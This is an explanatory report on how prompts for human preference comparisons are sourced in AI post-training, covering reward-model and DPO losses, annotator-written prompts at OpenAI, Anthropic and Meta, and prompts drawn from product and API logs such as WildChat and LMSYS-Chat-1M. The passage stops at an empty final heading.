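# Where the Prompts for Human Preference Data Come From

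## What preference prompts are and where they enter training

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini starts out as a language model that can do little more than continue a text. Its developer then trains it to answer questions and follow instructions, in a phase called post-training. In part of this phase, a person reads two or more answers to the same request, called a prompt, and picks the best one, and the developer trains on that choice. This judgment is called a preference comparison. Developers pay annotators to write prompts, judge answers or both. An annotator who judges answers is also called a rater.

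*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from comparisons between answers, largely picking up style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it practises on problems, typically in mathematics and code, whose answers a program can check. All three need prompts, but only preference fine-tuning also needs somebody to have compared answers to them.

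### One prompt, from the pool to the training run

Lambert gives the example of a user who writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Before a rater sees this message, it has to enter the prompt pool, the set from which the developer draws prompts for comparisons. Most of the history in this report happens at or before that step, and it leaves few traces in the finished data.

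Next the developer samples answers from the policy, which is the assistant model in training. One answer might briskly tell the user to practise a few times and stop overthinking. Another might start with sympathy and suggest a single run-through before bed. Developers have differed on how many answers they show raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about this work, reports that OpenAI showed between four and nine per prompt for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 showed two. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36, minus any ties. Meta's team chose pairs to "maximize the diversity of collected prompts". Showing fewer answers per prompt leaves raters time for more prompts.

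The rater might pick the sympathetic answer and may also record how strong the preference is. The resulting record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

Researchers discard some comparisons before training. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's team removed those in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using three annotators per pair and removing pairs with less than 70% agreement. With three annotators, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs remain. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a language model re-judges each pair, and the researchers discard pairs where its judgment contradicts the existing label. These filters are meant to remove unreliable labels, but they probably also remove a larger share of questions of taste than of questions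 with one right answer, because raters disagree more often about taste.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, four to eight answers to each, and a final set of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs, at $2 to $5 per human comparison. These are rules of thumb, not figures from any developer's records. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost $200,000 to $500,000, which is one reason to choose the prompts carefully.

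### What the raters decide and what the prompt mix decides

The usual next step is to train a reward model, a model that scores how good an answer to a prompt is. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the origin of each comparison as three draws in a row. The developer draws a prompt x from the prompt distribution μ, where μ(x) is how often that kind of prompt occurs. The policy produces two answers to x. Then a rater's choice settles which answer wins. The reward model learns from the results by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

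$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)\Big]$$

Here y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. The reward model gives answer y on prompt x a single-number score, r(x, y). The function σ(z) = 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so σ of the score difference can serve as the predicted probability that a rater prefers y⁺. 𝔼 is the average over prompts, in the proportions set by μ, and over the answers and choices that go with each prompt. The minus sign makes the loss lower when the prediction is better.

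If the reward model scores both answers equally, the predicted probability is one half and the loss on that comparison is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss.

Grouping the comparisons by prompt separates the two influences:

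$$L(r) = \sum_{x} \mu(x)\,\ell(x)$$

where ℓ(x) is the average loss over all comparisons of answers to x. The raters appear only inside ℓ(x), since their choices determine which answer carries the plus sign. The prompt distribution appears only as the weight in front. If coding questions make up 90% of the data and medical questions 10%, a given improvement on coding lowers the total loss nine times as much as the same improvement on medicine. And where μ(x) is zero, the raters' views on x, however firm, never enter at all. The reward model will still produce a score for an answer to such a question, but it has to extrapolate from other questions.

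Raters also cannot correct the mix of prompts through their choices, because they only compare answers to the same prompt. Any quantity f(x) that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), so adding it to the reward does not change the loss. A rater who thinks the questions are trivial or unlike anything a real person would ask cannot express that by choosing the better answer.

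Kim and colleagues regard the prompts as the dependable part of the data. They argue that prompts and answers come from "a well-understood and controllable data collection process", so more data reduces the uncertainty about them, while human preferences stay noisy however many one collects. They also object to earlier methods that guard against shifts in everything at once, including prompts, because such methods can give weight to very unlikely prompts and make training overly cautious. Their argument seems right about sampling error, but it does not cover a pool with the wrong mix of prompts. Drawing more prompts from μ improves the estimate of μ without bringing the data closer to the target distribution q, the mix that the developer wants the model to handle well. For example, another 100,000 coding questions would not show what people prefer in an answer about medication.

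### Training the policy directly

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. In the notation above, its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}|x)}\right)\right]$$

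The policy in training, π_θ, assigns a probability to each answer, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning. DPO replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with a log-ratio, which measures how much likelier the answer is under the new policy than under the reference, multiplied by a constant β that controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls this an implicit reward because it takes the place of the score, and adds that such methods generally do worse than explicit reward models at the scoring task itself. Both losses use μ in the same way, but in DPO it weights the updates to the assistant directly, with no scoring model in between.

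### Rated prompts and optimized prompts

With a separate reward model a further set of prompts comes into play, and it is easy to confuse with the rated one. Once the reward model exists, the developer gives the policy prompts, lets it answer, scores the answers and adjusts the policy toward higher scores:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\ y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

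The KL term penalizes drift from the reference model. The prompts used at this stage have distribution ρ, which may differ from μ. Nobody has to judge answers to these prompts, so they cost far less and a developer can use many more of them.

The gap between ρ and μ matters because the reward model has learned only from μ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* treats a reward model that predicts 68% to 75% of held-out human choices as good, so even a good model gets a quarter to a third of them wrong on familiar kinds of question. The errors may be worse on unfamiliar kinds, and Zhong and colleagues list weak generalization beyond the training data among the main reasons reward models mislead policies. One remedy they describe is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes.

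DPO on a fixed set of comparisons has no such gap, because the model is optimized on the same prompts whose answers were rated. Alibaba's Qwen team reintroduced the gap with Qwen2, according to Chalkidis. The team first ran DPO on a ready-made preference set. In a later stage, a reward model picked the best and worst of the policy's fresh answers, and the team ran DPO on those pairs without a person judging each one. When developers describe a model's "prompts", they can therefore mean the prompts used for rating, for optimization or for supervised fine-tuning, and they do not always make clear which.

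### Where the prompts come from

Preference prompts come from four main sources. Annotators write some themselves, as at Anthropic and Meta, where the person who judged the answers had usually just written the prompt. Others come from user traffic, meaning prompts that people sent to an API or a chat product for their own purposes. This was OpenAI's main source for InstructGPT. People or models also write prompts for each entry in a task taxonomy, which is a list of the kinds of request a model should handle. Finally, adversarial writers try to draw harmful or rule-breaking answers so that raters have some to judge.

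In practice these sources overlap. The people who write adversarial prompts are often the same annotators who write ordinary ones, working under different instructions. Anthropic and Meta both collected adversarial prompts separately from ordinary helpfulness data. A developer who combines several sources has to choose their proportions, which determine much of μ.

### How much developers disclose

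Chalkidis searched the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions about alignment data, including how the developer selects prompts. He calls prompt selection "under-documented" and finds that most of the detail comes from the early papers of 2022 and 2023. He found nothing further about it for GPT-4 and its successors, or for Claude after 2022. Google's Gemini 1.5 report contains a line about covering safety policies and use cases, and Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions classifiers that select high-quality prompts. The Qwen2 report is more specific. A tagging program labelled a large collection of instructions, and the team chose representative ones by criteria including diversity and complexity. But Chalkidis could not tell whether the team applied this to comparison data or only to supervised fine-tuning.

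His sample omits some developers, including the makers of OLMo, an unusually open project, so his conclusion applies to the large commercial families. He suggests several reasons for the silence besides trade secrecy: developers now write mostly about reasoning and agents, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and AI judges have taken over part of the raters' work. AI judges change who supplies the labels, but developers still need a source of prompts. Outside researchers work largely with public collections such as Nvidia's HelpSteer3, one of four sources in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. Chalkidis notes that outsiders don't know how closely such collections resemble the developers' own.

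In 2026 new laws forced some further disclosure. A California statute on training data took effect in January, and OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a document in response, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among its sources. The European Union also requires a public summary of training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin has found 80 such summaries and grades them in *GPAI Training Transparency*. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades cover all training content, and preference prompts are only a small part of that.

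OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms the broad categories. OpenAI "may use" interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. OpenAI and its vendors also create data, in part with experienced professionals who reproduce real office work, and its earlier models generate examples for purposes including instruction following and safety. The company gives no proportions for these sources, does not mention preference comparisons, and does not explain how it chooses the prompts that raters see. The EU template gives it little reason to. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help parties such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and a copyright holder needs to know where material came from, not how often each kind of question appears. A developer could still publish more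 in a technical report, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT before either law existed.

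## Prompts written by annotators

OpenAI had annotators write the first prompts for InstructGPT because few of the prompts that customers sent to GPT-3 through its API were usable. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so a customer who wanted film ideas might type "indie movie ideas:", add an idea or two and let the model extend the list, instead of just asking for ideas as they would with an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that GPT-3's customers seldom sent direct requests, and that gathering prompts from users works only "once you have a model that accepts instruction-like prompts". OpenAI used the annotators' prompts to train an initial InstructGPT by supervised fine-tuning, and released it on the API in early 2021. Customers then began sending instructions, and OpenAI took its prompts from them for most of the project.

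Any new kind of assistant has the same problem, because nobody has sent it requests yet and messages to older products may take a different form.

### What OpenAI asked its annotators to write

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful answers, but not for skill at thinking up requests. It then gave them three kinds of writing task, which it called plain, few-shot and user-based.

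For plain prompts, annotators made up any tasks they liked, as long as the tasks varied enough. These instructions are easy to explain and require no information about customers, but the range of prompts depends on what a few dozen people happen to think of.

For a few-shot prompt, the annotator wrote one instruction and several queries with their correct responses. In OpenAI's example, the instruction is to give the sentiment of a tweet, the queries are tweets, and each response is "Positive" or "Negative". OpenAI turned K such pairs into K training examples by holding back one response at a time. Each example contains the instruction, the other K−1 pairs, and the query whose response the model must supply. An annotator who writes 20 instructions with five pairs each therefore produces 100 examples for supervised fine-tuning but only 20 different tasks, and the five examples for each task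 contain the same five queries rearranged. The method probably suits preference comparisons less well, since raters have little to compare in two one-word answers.

User-based prompts were based on applications to the waiting list for OpenAI's API, in which people described what they wanted to build. To keep applicants anonymous, OpenAI had a separate labeler read a list of applications and write vague, high-level tasks that left out details specific to any applicant. Annotators then wrote prompts for those tasks. For example, an application to draft replies to complaints at a particular hotel chain might become "reply to a customer complaint", and the annotator would have to invent the hotel and the complaint. Of the three briefs, this one ties the subjects of the prompts most closely to real demand, but the applications describe what people planned to build rather than messages they had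 sent.

Labelers' prompts remained in the comparison data after customers' prompts became available. Chalkidis counts about 10,000 from labelers and 41,000 from customers, so labelers wrote about a fifth of the comparison prompts (μ in the notation of the previous section). Customers supplied only the prompts, and the hired labelers ranked the answers, so OpenAI did not need to collect comparisons from customers. Chalkidis finds it unclear how it could have done so without training them. For the reinforcement learning that followed, OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts (ρ), all from the API and none written by labelers.

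### Writing at the moment of rating

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected prompts during conversations instead of assembling a pool in advance. Crowdworkers opened a chat window and asked for help with any text-based task, or raised any subject that interested them. At each turn they saw two answers, chose the more helpful and honest one, and wrote their next message in reply to it.

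A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Anthropic gathered some 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, which suggests roughly 30,000 conversations, each opening on a subject the annotator freely chose. The later messages depended partly on the model's answers. Someone who asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat will follow up differently after a vague answer than after a detailed one. Anthropic also changed the models during the project, updating them about once a week in the last phase, so the mix of follow-up messages probably shifted.

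One clear advantage of this arrangement over OpenAI's is that the person judging the answers knows what the question meant. OpenAI's labelers mostly judged answers to strangers' prompts. The researchers told them to infer the user's intent and skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and acknowledged that a labeler's reading could differ from what the user wanted.

The disadvantage is that the writer can choose questions that are quick to judge, and being paid by the task gives them a financial reason to do so. Anthropic recruited through Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, and through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where it paid by the task. The team found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay. But workers on Mechanical Turk took on more tasks and got through conversations faster, and in a typical week they produced 80%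 to 85% of the comparisons from Anthropic's regular workers.

Meta used a similar procedure a year later. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different variants of the model, and recorded whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta used two answers mainly to collect more diverse prompts. Ranking nine answers to a single prompt yields 36 comparisons, while an annotator who compares two answers at a time has to write 36 messages to produce as many.

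OpenAI's experience with the reward model for InstructGPT supports Meta's reasoning. Comparisons from the same prompt were so strongly correlated that when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to keep each prompt's comparisons together and process them as one unit. Thirty-six comparisons on one prompt contain much less information than 36 on different prompts. However, Touvron and colleagues did not report comparing the two formats directly, and they wrote that other strategies were worth considering. Annotators must also write more messages in the two-answer format, so its benefit depends on how long they keep having new ideas.

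Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest models each time. The dialogues averaged 3.9 turns, so they probably covered far fewer separate subjects than that. According to Chalkidis, Meta added an editing step for Llama 3 in 2024, in which annotators could rewrite the better answer or send the model feedback to improve it. This feedback is also a kind of prompt, but it comes from someone whose job is to improve the answer, while an ordinary user may just give up.

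Who writes the prompts also matters. Before collecting comparisons, Meta bought 27,540 supervised fine-tuning examples in which annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. Touvron and colleagues observed that different vendors and platforms could lead to markedly different models, but they did not separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers. Meta tested these annotators on grammar, reading comprehension, writing style and sensitive topics, and content managers approved the examples by hand. Chalkidis could not tell whether the people who wrote prompts for comparisons went through the same checks.

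### When a few people write most of the prompts

Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations, judged them mainly on sophistication and variety, and kept the best workers as regulars. They later had about 30 regulars, half from each platform, and sent them guidance over Slack, including a message about more advanced ways of using the model.

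Anthropic's researchers checked workers' writing instead of their choices between answers because they conjectured that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge answers well. Their evidence for this is weak, since they agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons, a rate they called poor. But agreement is a bad measure of a prompt writer. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because the better answer was harder to identify. A developer who dropped writers with low scores would lose many of the most demanding prompts.

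*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) measured how a dataset is affected when a few people write much of it. The paper studied three collections of test questions for language models in which each question was labeled with its writer. In OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24%. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict who had written each question. It identified that writer's questions with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91.

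They then trained the model without the questions written by five minor contributors and tested it on those questions alone. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size for all five groups of contributors they tried. On the other two collections, accuracy dropped in about half the cases.

To check whether some people simply write harder questions, the researchers left the questions of each of the top five writers out of training, one writer at a time, and then moved 10% to 30% of them back in. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, this raised accuracy on the writer's remaining questions by 10 to 20 points. Such a small addition would hardly help if the questions were just difficult, so the model must have been learning the writer's habits. The effect was marginal on MNLI, a collection of about 400,000 sentence pairs in which no writer was so dominant.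 More data and a more even spread of writers seem to reduce the problem.

These figures do not carry over to chat data, because the prompts were questions with fixed answers rather than requests to an assistant, and BERT is tiny by current standards. There is still reason to expect some version of the problem in chat data, particularly when writers judge the answers to their own prompts. If the same 20 people write most of the prompts and rate the answers, they determine both the prompt distribution μ(x) and the choices inside ℓ(x). If one prolific worker always opens with "Hey, quick question" and prefers short answers, the reward model could learn that this opening calls for a short answer, even though the link exists only in that worker's habits.

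Geva and colleagues recommend testing models during data collection, using examples from writers who contributed nothing to the training data. A developer can then recruit more widely while there is still budget.

Annotators who write many prompts also run short of ideas. Anthropic discouraged repetition, but its researchers suspected that this led experienced workers into more esoteric conversations. Such a rule makes a pool of prompts more varied, but it can also move the pool away from the target distribution, because real users repeatedly ask the same ordinary things. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) considered human-written instruction data "limited in quantity, diversity, and creativity". Their method, Self-Instruct, had a language model generate new instructions instead.

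### Patterns that come from the instructions

Some of the sameness in written data comes from the developer's instructions, which usually contain a few examples that annotators imitate. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the instructions for 14 language-understanding datasets with the questions that crowdworkers wrote. On average, the most common word pattern in a dataset's examples appeared in 72.7% of those examples and 60.5% of the collected questions.

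In one dataset of questions about how long events last, every example in the instructions asked "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions, although writers could have asked for "the duration" or "how much time". In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, writers used a standard phrasing to ask for somebody's name more often than the examples did, in about 59% of the collected questions compared with about 36% of the examples.

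The researchers argue that these phrasings come from the instructions and are not just the natural way to ask such things, because datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. For two of the datasets, they also compared questions that people wrote with and without examples, and found the pattern substantially less common when people saw no examples. That comparison is the better evidence because it changes only the instructions.

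The patterns affect what a model learns. When the researchers trained smaller models only on questions that followed the pattern, the models scored 55.9 on average on test questions of the same form and 42.2 on the rest. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap, with scores of 56.4 and 52.4. Larger models were less sensitive. Most of the datasets consisted of questions about a text, and the researchers counted only simple word patterns, so their results provide little evidence about subtler imitation, such as writers borrowing the subject or tone of an example.

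That kind of imitation may matter more for preference prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces instructions for annotators that include sample questions about flights from Dallas to Atlanta and about a new dog and a cat. Anthropic included the questions to explain how to judge answers, but they may also have led annotators to ask more about travel and pets.

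Parmar and colleagues suggest that developers diversify the examples, look for recurring word patterns while the data is coming in, and check afterwards whether a model's performance depends on those patterns. To diversify the examples, they propose keeping a growing pool of varied submissions and giving each annotator a different random sample. Adding more examples may not be enough, because several datasets in which writers amplified the pattern had relatively long lists of examples. OpenAI's user-based brief avoids part of the problem because it describes a task to the writer without giving sample wording to copy.

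### Writers who use chatbots

Since the end of 2022, annotators with a quota to fill have also been able to ask a chatbot for text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how common this was on Mechanical Turk around 1 June 2023. They paid workers a dollar to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words, and got 46 distinct summaries from 44 people.

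General-purpose detectors did badly on such text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. So they trained their own classifier on human summaries from an earlier version of the task and on 320 summaries by ChatGPT. In tests it was right 97% to 99% of the time. It attributed 21 of the 46 new summaries, or 46%, to a chatbot. When the researchers required 98% certainty, the number fell to 15, or 33%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31% to 61% for the first estimate and 20% to 45% for the second.

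The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier rated all five as human. Pasting alone was weak evidence of chatbot use, because many people had copied phrases from the abstract they were summarizing. But 13 pasted summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, and the classifier attributed ten of them to a chatbot. The two methods support each other, though neither proves that a worker used a chatbot.

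The researchers chose summarizing because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the figures probably overstate the problem for simple prompts. Typing a one-line question takes less effort than asking another chatbot to think of one. Workers should be more tempted to use a chatbot when the brief calls for long, difficult or unusual prompts and the pay is per item. Chatbot use would also be harder to detect in short prompts than in summaries, because a single question gives a classifier little text. Logging keystrokes would still catch pasting, but not a worker who retypes what the chatbot wrote.

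Prompts that annotators get from a chatbot would undermine the reason for hiring people. Veselovsky and colleagues attributed their classifier's accuracy to a lack of diversity in ChatGPT's summaries, and prompts from a chatbot may be similarly uniform. They also found in their logs that workers often copied the task instructions, presumably to paste them into ChatGPT. If prompt writers do the same, they give the developer's instructions to a chatbot, and the developer pays a person's rate for prompts it could have generated itself.

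### Professional writers

Crowdworkers can ask about law or medicine, but they may not know what a lawyer or doctor would ask, or which of two detailed answers is right. Developers now also hire professionals, as OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra confirms. It is harder to find out how developers instruct these professionals. Chalkidis quotes Anthropic's statement, in its 2024 documentation for Claude 3, that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, and notes a similar statement for Claude 4. He also quotes Meta's model card for Llama 4, which mentions human-generated data from vendors. None of these statements describes how anyone briefs prompt writers or reviews their work.

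The older projects suggest two problems with prompts written by experts. In a field with few available specialists, a small number of people will almost inevitably write most of the prompts. The prompts are also harder to review, since Anthropic's workers agreed less on difficult subjects, even those that needed no professional training. A low agreement score on a tax question could mean that the question is badly written or that the reviewer does not know tax law.

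Expert prompts probably need expert raters too. In 2022 Anthropic hired professional writers to compose whole conversations, including the assistant's side, and asked crowdworkers to compare the writers' answers with the model's. The crowdworkers preferred the model's answers about 57% of the time. Anthropic warned against reading this as a measure of real-world performance, and it is unclear whether the model wrote better answers or the crowdworkers missed what the professionals had done well. If the person who wrote an expert prompt also judges the answers, as in Anthropic's and Meta's procedures, the rater knows the subject, but a single specialist then decides both what the model is trained on and which answer is better.

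## Prompts taken from API and product traffic

A company with a working product receives far more prompts than annotators could write, and the people who send them want the answers. Before raters can use these prompts, the company must decide which interface to take them from, where one prompt ends and the next begins, how many to accept from each person, and who will judge the answers. OpenAI described most of these decisions for InstructGPT.

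### From OpenAI's Playground to the labelers

OpenAI took its customers' prompts from the Playground, a web page where they could type something and read the model's reply. Customers repeatedly saw a notice there that OpenAI could train on their data. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers used no data from customers' finished applications, which send requests to the API automatically. This excluded people who used OpenAI's models through somebody else's product. If a travel company built a booking assistant on the API, the pool might contain sample questions that its developer tried in the Playground, but not the questions that travellers asked later.

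OpenAI removed near-duplicates and personal details, and accepted at most 200 prompts from any one user. It then assigned each user to either the training data or the test data, so that one customer's habits could not appear in both. The training sets contained these numbers of prompts:

| Stage of training | Written by labelers | Sent by users |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
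| Preference comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Chalkidis's larger totals for the comparisons also include prompts that OpenAI held back for validation. The average user contributed about five prompts to the comparisons, which suggests roughly 5,000 users.

The labelers ranked newly sampled answers to the prompts. They marked 7.9% of the prompts in the comparison training data as ambiguous. They marked 15.5% as text for the model to continue, although the models in the Playground already accepted direct instructions. OpenAI's made-up but realistic examples of user prompts include a request to look up "cowboy" on Google, which InstructGPT could not do, and another that says only "start with where".

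### How researchers outside the companies collected logs

Researchers without their own product can collect prompts by offering people access to someone else's. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave visitors free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to record and publish their conversations. They hosted the chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, from April 2023 through April 2024, and did not ask visitors to create an account.

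The chat software sent the whole conversation back to the model with each new message, and the server stored every turn separately. A four-turn conversation therefore left four records, all containing the first message. To join the records, Zhao and colleagues matched the repeated text, the IP address and the request headers, which are technical details a browser sends with each request. Some visitors' IP addresses changed partway through a conversation, so the researchers relaxed the IP requirement when necessary. They rebuilt 1,054,528 conversations from 2,713,695 turns, kept 14,743 for a benchmark and released the rest.

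Anyone who draws prompts from such a log has to choose whether to sample users, conversations or turns. WildChat conversations average about 2.5 turns, but 3.7% have more than ten, so these long conversations contain at least 16% of all turns. Sampling turns at random would give them more than four times the weight that sampling conversations at random would.

Using only opening messages avoids this problem but loses follow-ups such as "make it shorter". About 41% of WildChat conversations have at least one follow-up. To judge an answer to a follow-up, raters must also see the earlier exchange, including the original model's replies. The policy then has to continue a conversation that the user began with a different model.

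*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 on a free site that offered 25 models. Visitors could chat with one model, compare two of their choice, or enter a "battle" between two anonymous models chosen at random. The researchers regularly published model leaderboards to keep people interested.

Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B because it was the site's default model. Zheng and colleagues still considered the prompts valuable, since other models can supply new answers to them. This works well for opening messages but less well for follow-ups, which depend on the answers the visitor got.

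### Different products attract different requests

Each of the two free sites had just over 200,000 visitors, judging by IP addresses, and neither required registration. People used them for different things. When Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of WildChat's English conversations by their opening message, 61.9% asked for help with writing and 6.7% for help with coding. Zheng and colleagues sorted the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters and found that most concerned coding and software. The methods differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap, and a site that ranks language models is likely to attract programmers.

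Two of the 20 clusters contained many prompts with the same template, and Zheng and colleagues suspected that scripts had submitted them in bulk. They cautioned that their topic shares might not match real-world use.

People also write differently when they expect others to see the conversation. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns as harmful in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but 0.16% in ShareGPT, which consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to make public.

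For comparison, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports from OpenAI's own logs that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming a relatively small share. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations and describes it as consumer use.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied the same categories to 37,845 Australian conversations from a later release of WildChat. It classed 61.1% as related to work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's worldwide data. In 74.8%, the user wanted the model to produce something, such as an essay or a translation, compared with 39.8% in OpenAI's data.

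Ma and colleagues suggest that this may be a local pattern of use, though they warn that WildChat's visitors selected themselves and that the comparison is not controlled. They also drew 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other countries, and the work-related share was 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China. All four shares are above OpenAI's worldwide figure, so self-selection is a more likely explanation for the gap than a pattern specific to Australia.

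The Australian data also changed abruptly over time. Self-expression, which includes chitchat and personal reflection, rose from 13.7% of conversations in December 2024 to 60.1% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues mention growing familiarity with chatbots and better models as possible reasons, but a change in who visited the site could also explain the rise. A developer who took prompts from the December log would get a very different pool from one who used the June log.

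Small differences between usage studies mean little, because language models do most of the labelling. A separate study, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its classifier of users' intent scored only 0.55 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's precision for self-expression was 0.35, so about two-thirds of the conversations it put in that category belonged elsewhere.

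Prompts also differ between consumer and business use. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude.ai, its chat product, as a record of consumer use and its API as one of mostly business use. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding tasks moving from Claude.ai to more automated workflows on the API. A developer who sampled only the chat product during such a shift would see the share of coding prompts fall, even if customers used the model for coding as much as before. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) has a similar gap because it excludes the coding product Codex and the enterprise and education plans, and it acknowledges that it therefore understates use at work and in education.

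InstructGPT's prompts look unusual beside this newer data. Labelers classed 45.6% of them as requests to generate text and only 15% as questions to answer, while about 42% of ChatGPT requests ask for information or advice, though the categories do not match exactly. The difference in language is clearer. Over 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly wrote in another language.

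### Requests that people do not send

Even a complete log of every product would omit the requests that people decided not to make. Suppose the target distribution q is the mix of requests that people would send if they expected good answers to all of them, and s(x) is the chance that someone with request x sends it through the logged interface. The log then has the distribution

$$\mu(x) = \frac{q(x)\,s(x)}{\sum_{x'} q(x')\,s(x')}$$

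For example, suppose a fifth of the requests people have are about health and the rest are about writing. If people send all their writing requests but only a quarter of their health requests, health makes up 0.05/0.85 of the log, or about 6%. A developer who knew s(x), the fraction of each kind of request that people send, could correct this by giving the health prompts more weight. But the log does not contain s(x), and no weighting can recover a kind of request that nobody sends.

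Several recent findings suggest s(x) changes as people get used to a model. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which followed individual users' conversations over time, began with a narrow set of uses and gradually moved on to sensitive subjects such as health and mental health. The researchers think this may be a sign of growing trust. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude attempted higher-value tasks and succeeded more often. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, the difference in success remained after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country. OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

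OpenAI's last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, a number that can only rise. Anthropic's comparison has a different weakness, since the people who stay for six months may have been more ambitious from the start. The *Bowling with ChatGPT* result is the most direct of the three because it concerns changes in what the same people ask about. If it holds generally, a log mostly from new users will contain too few questions about health, and a developer may mistake this for a lack of interest.

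### Users' habits settle quickly

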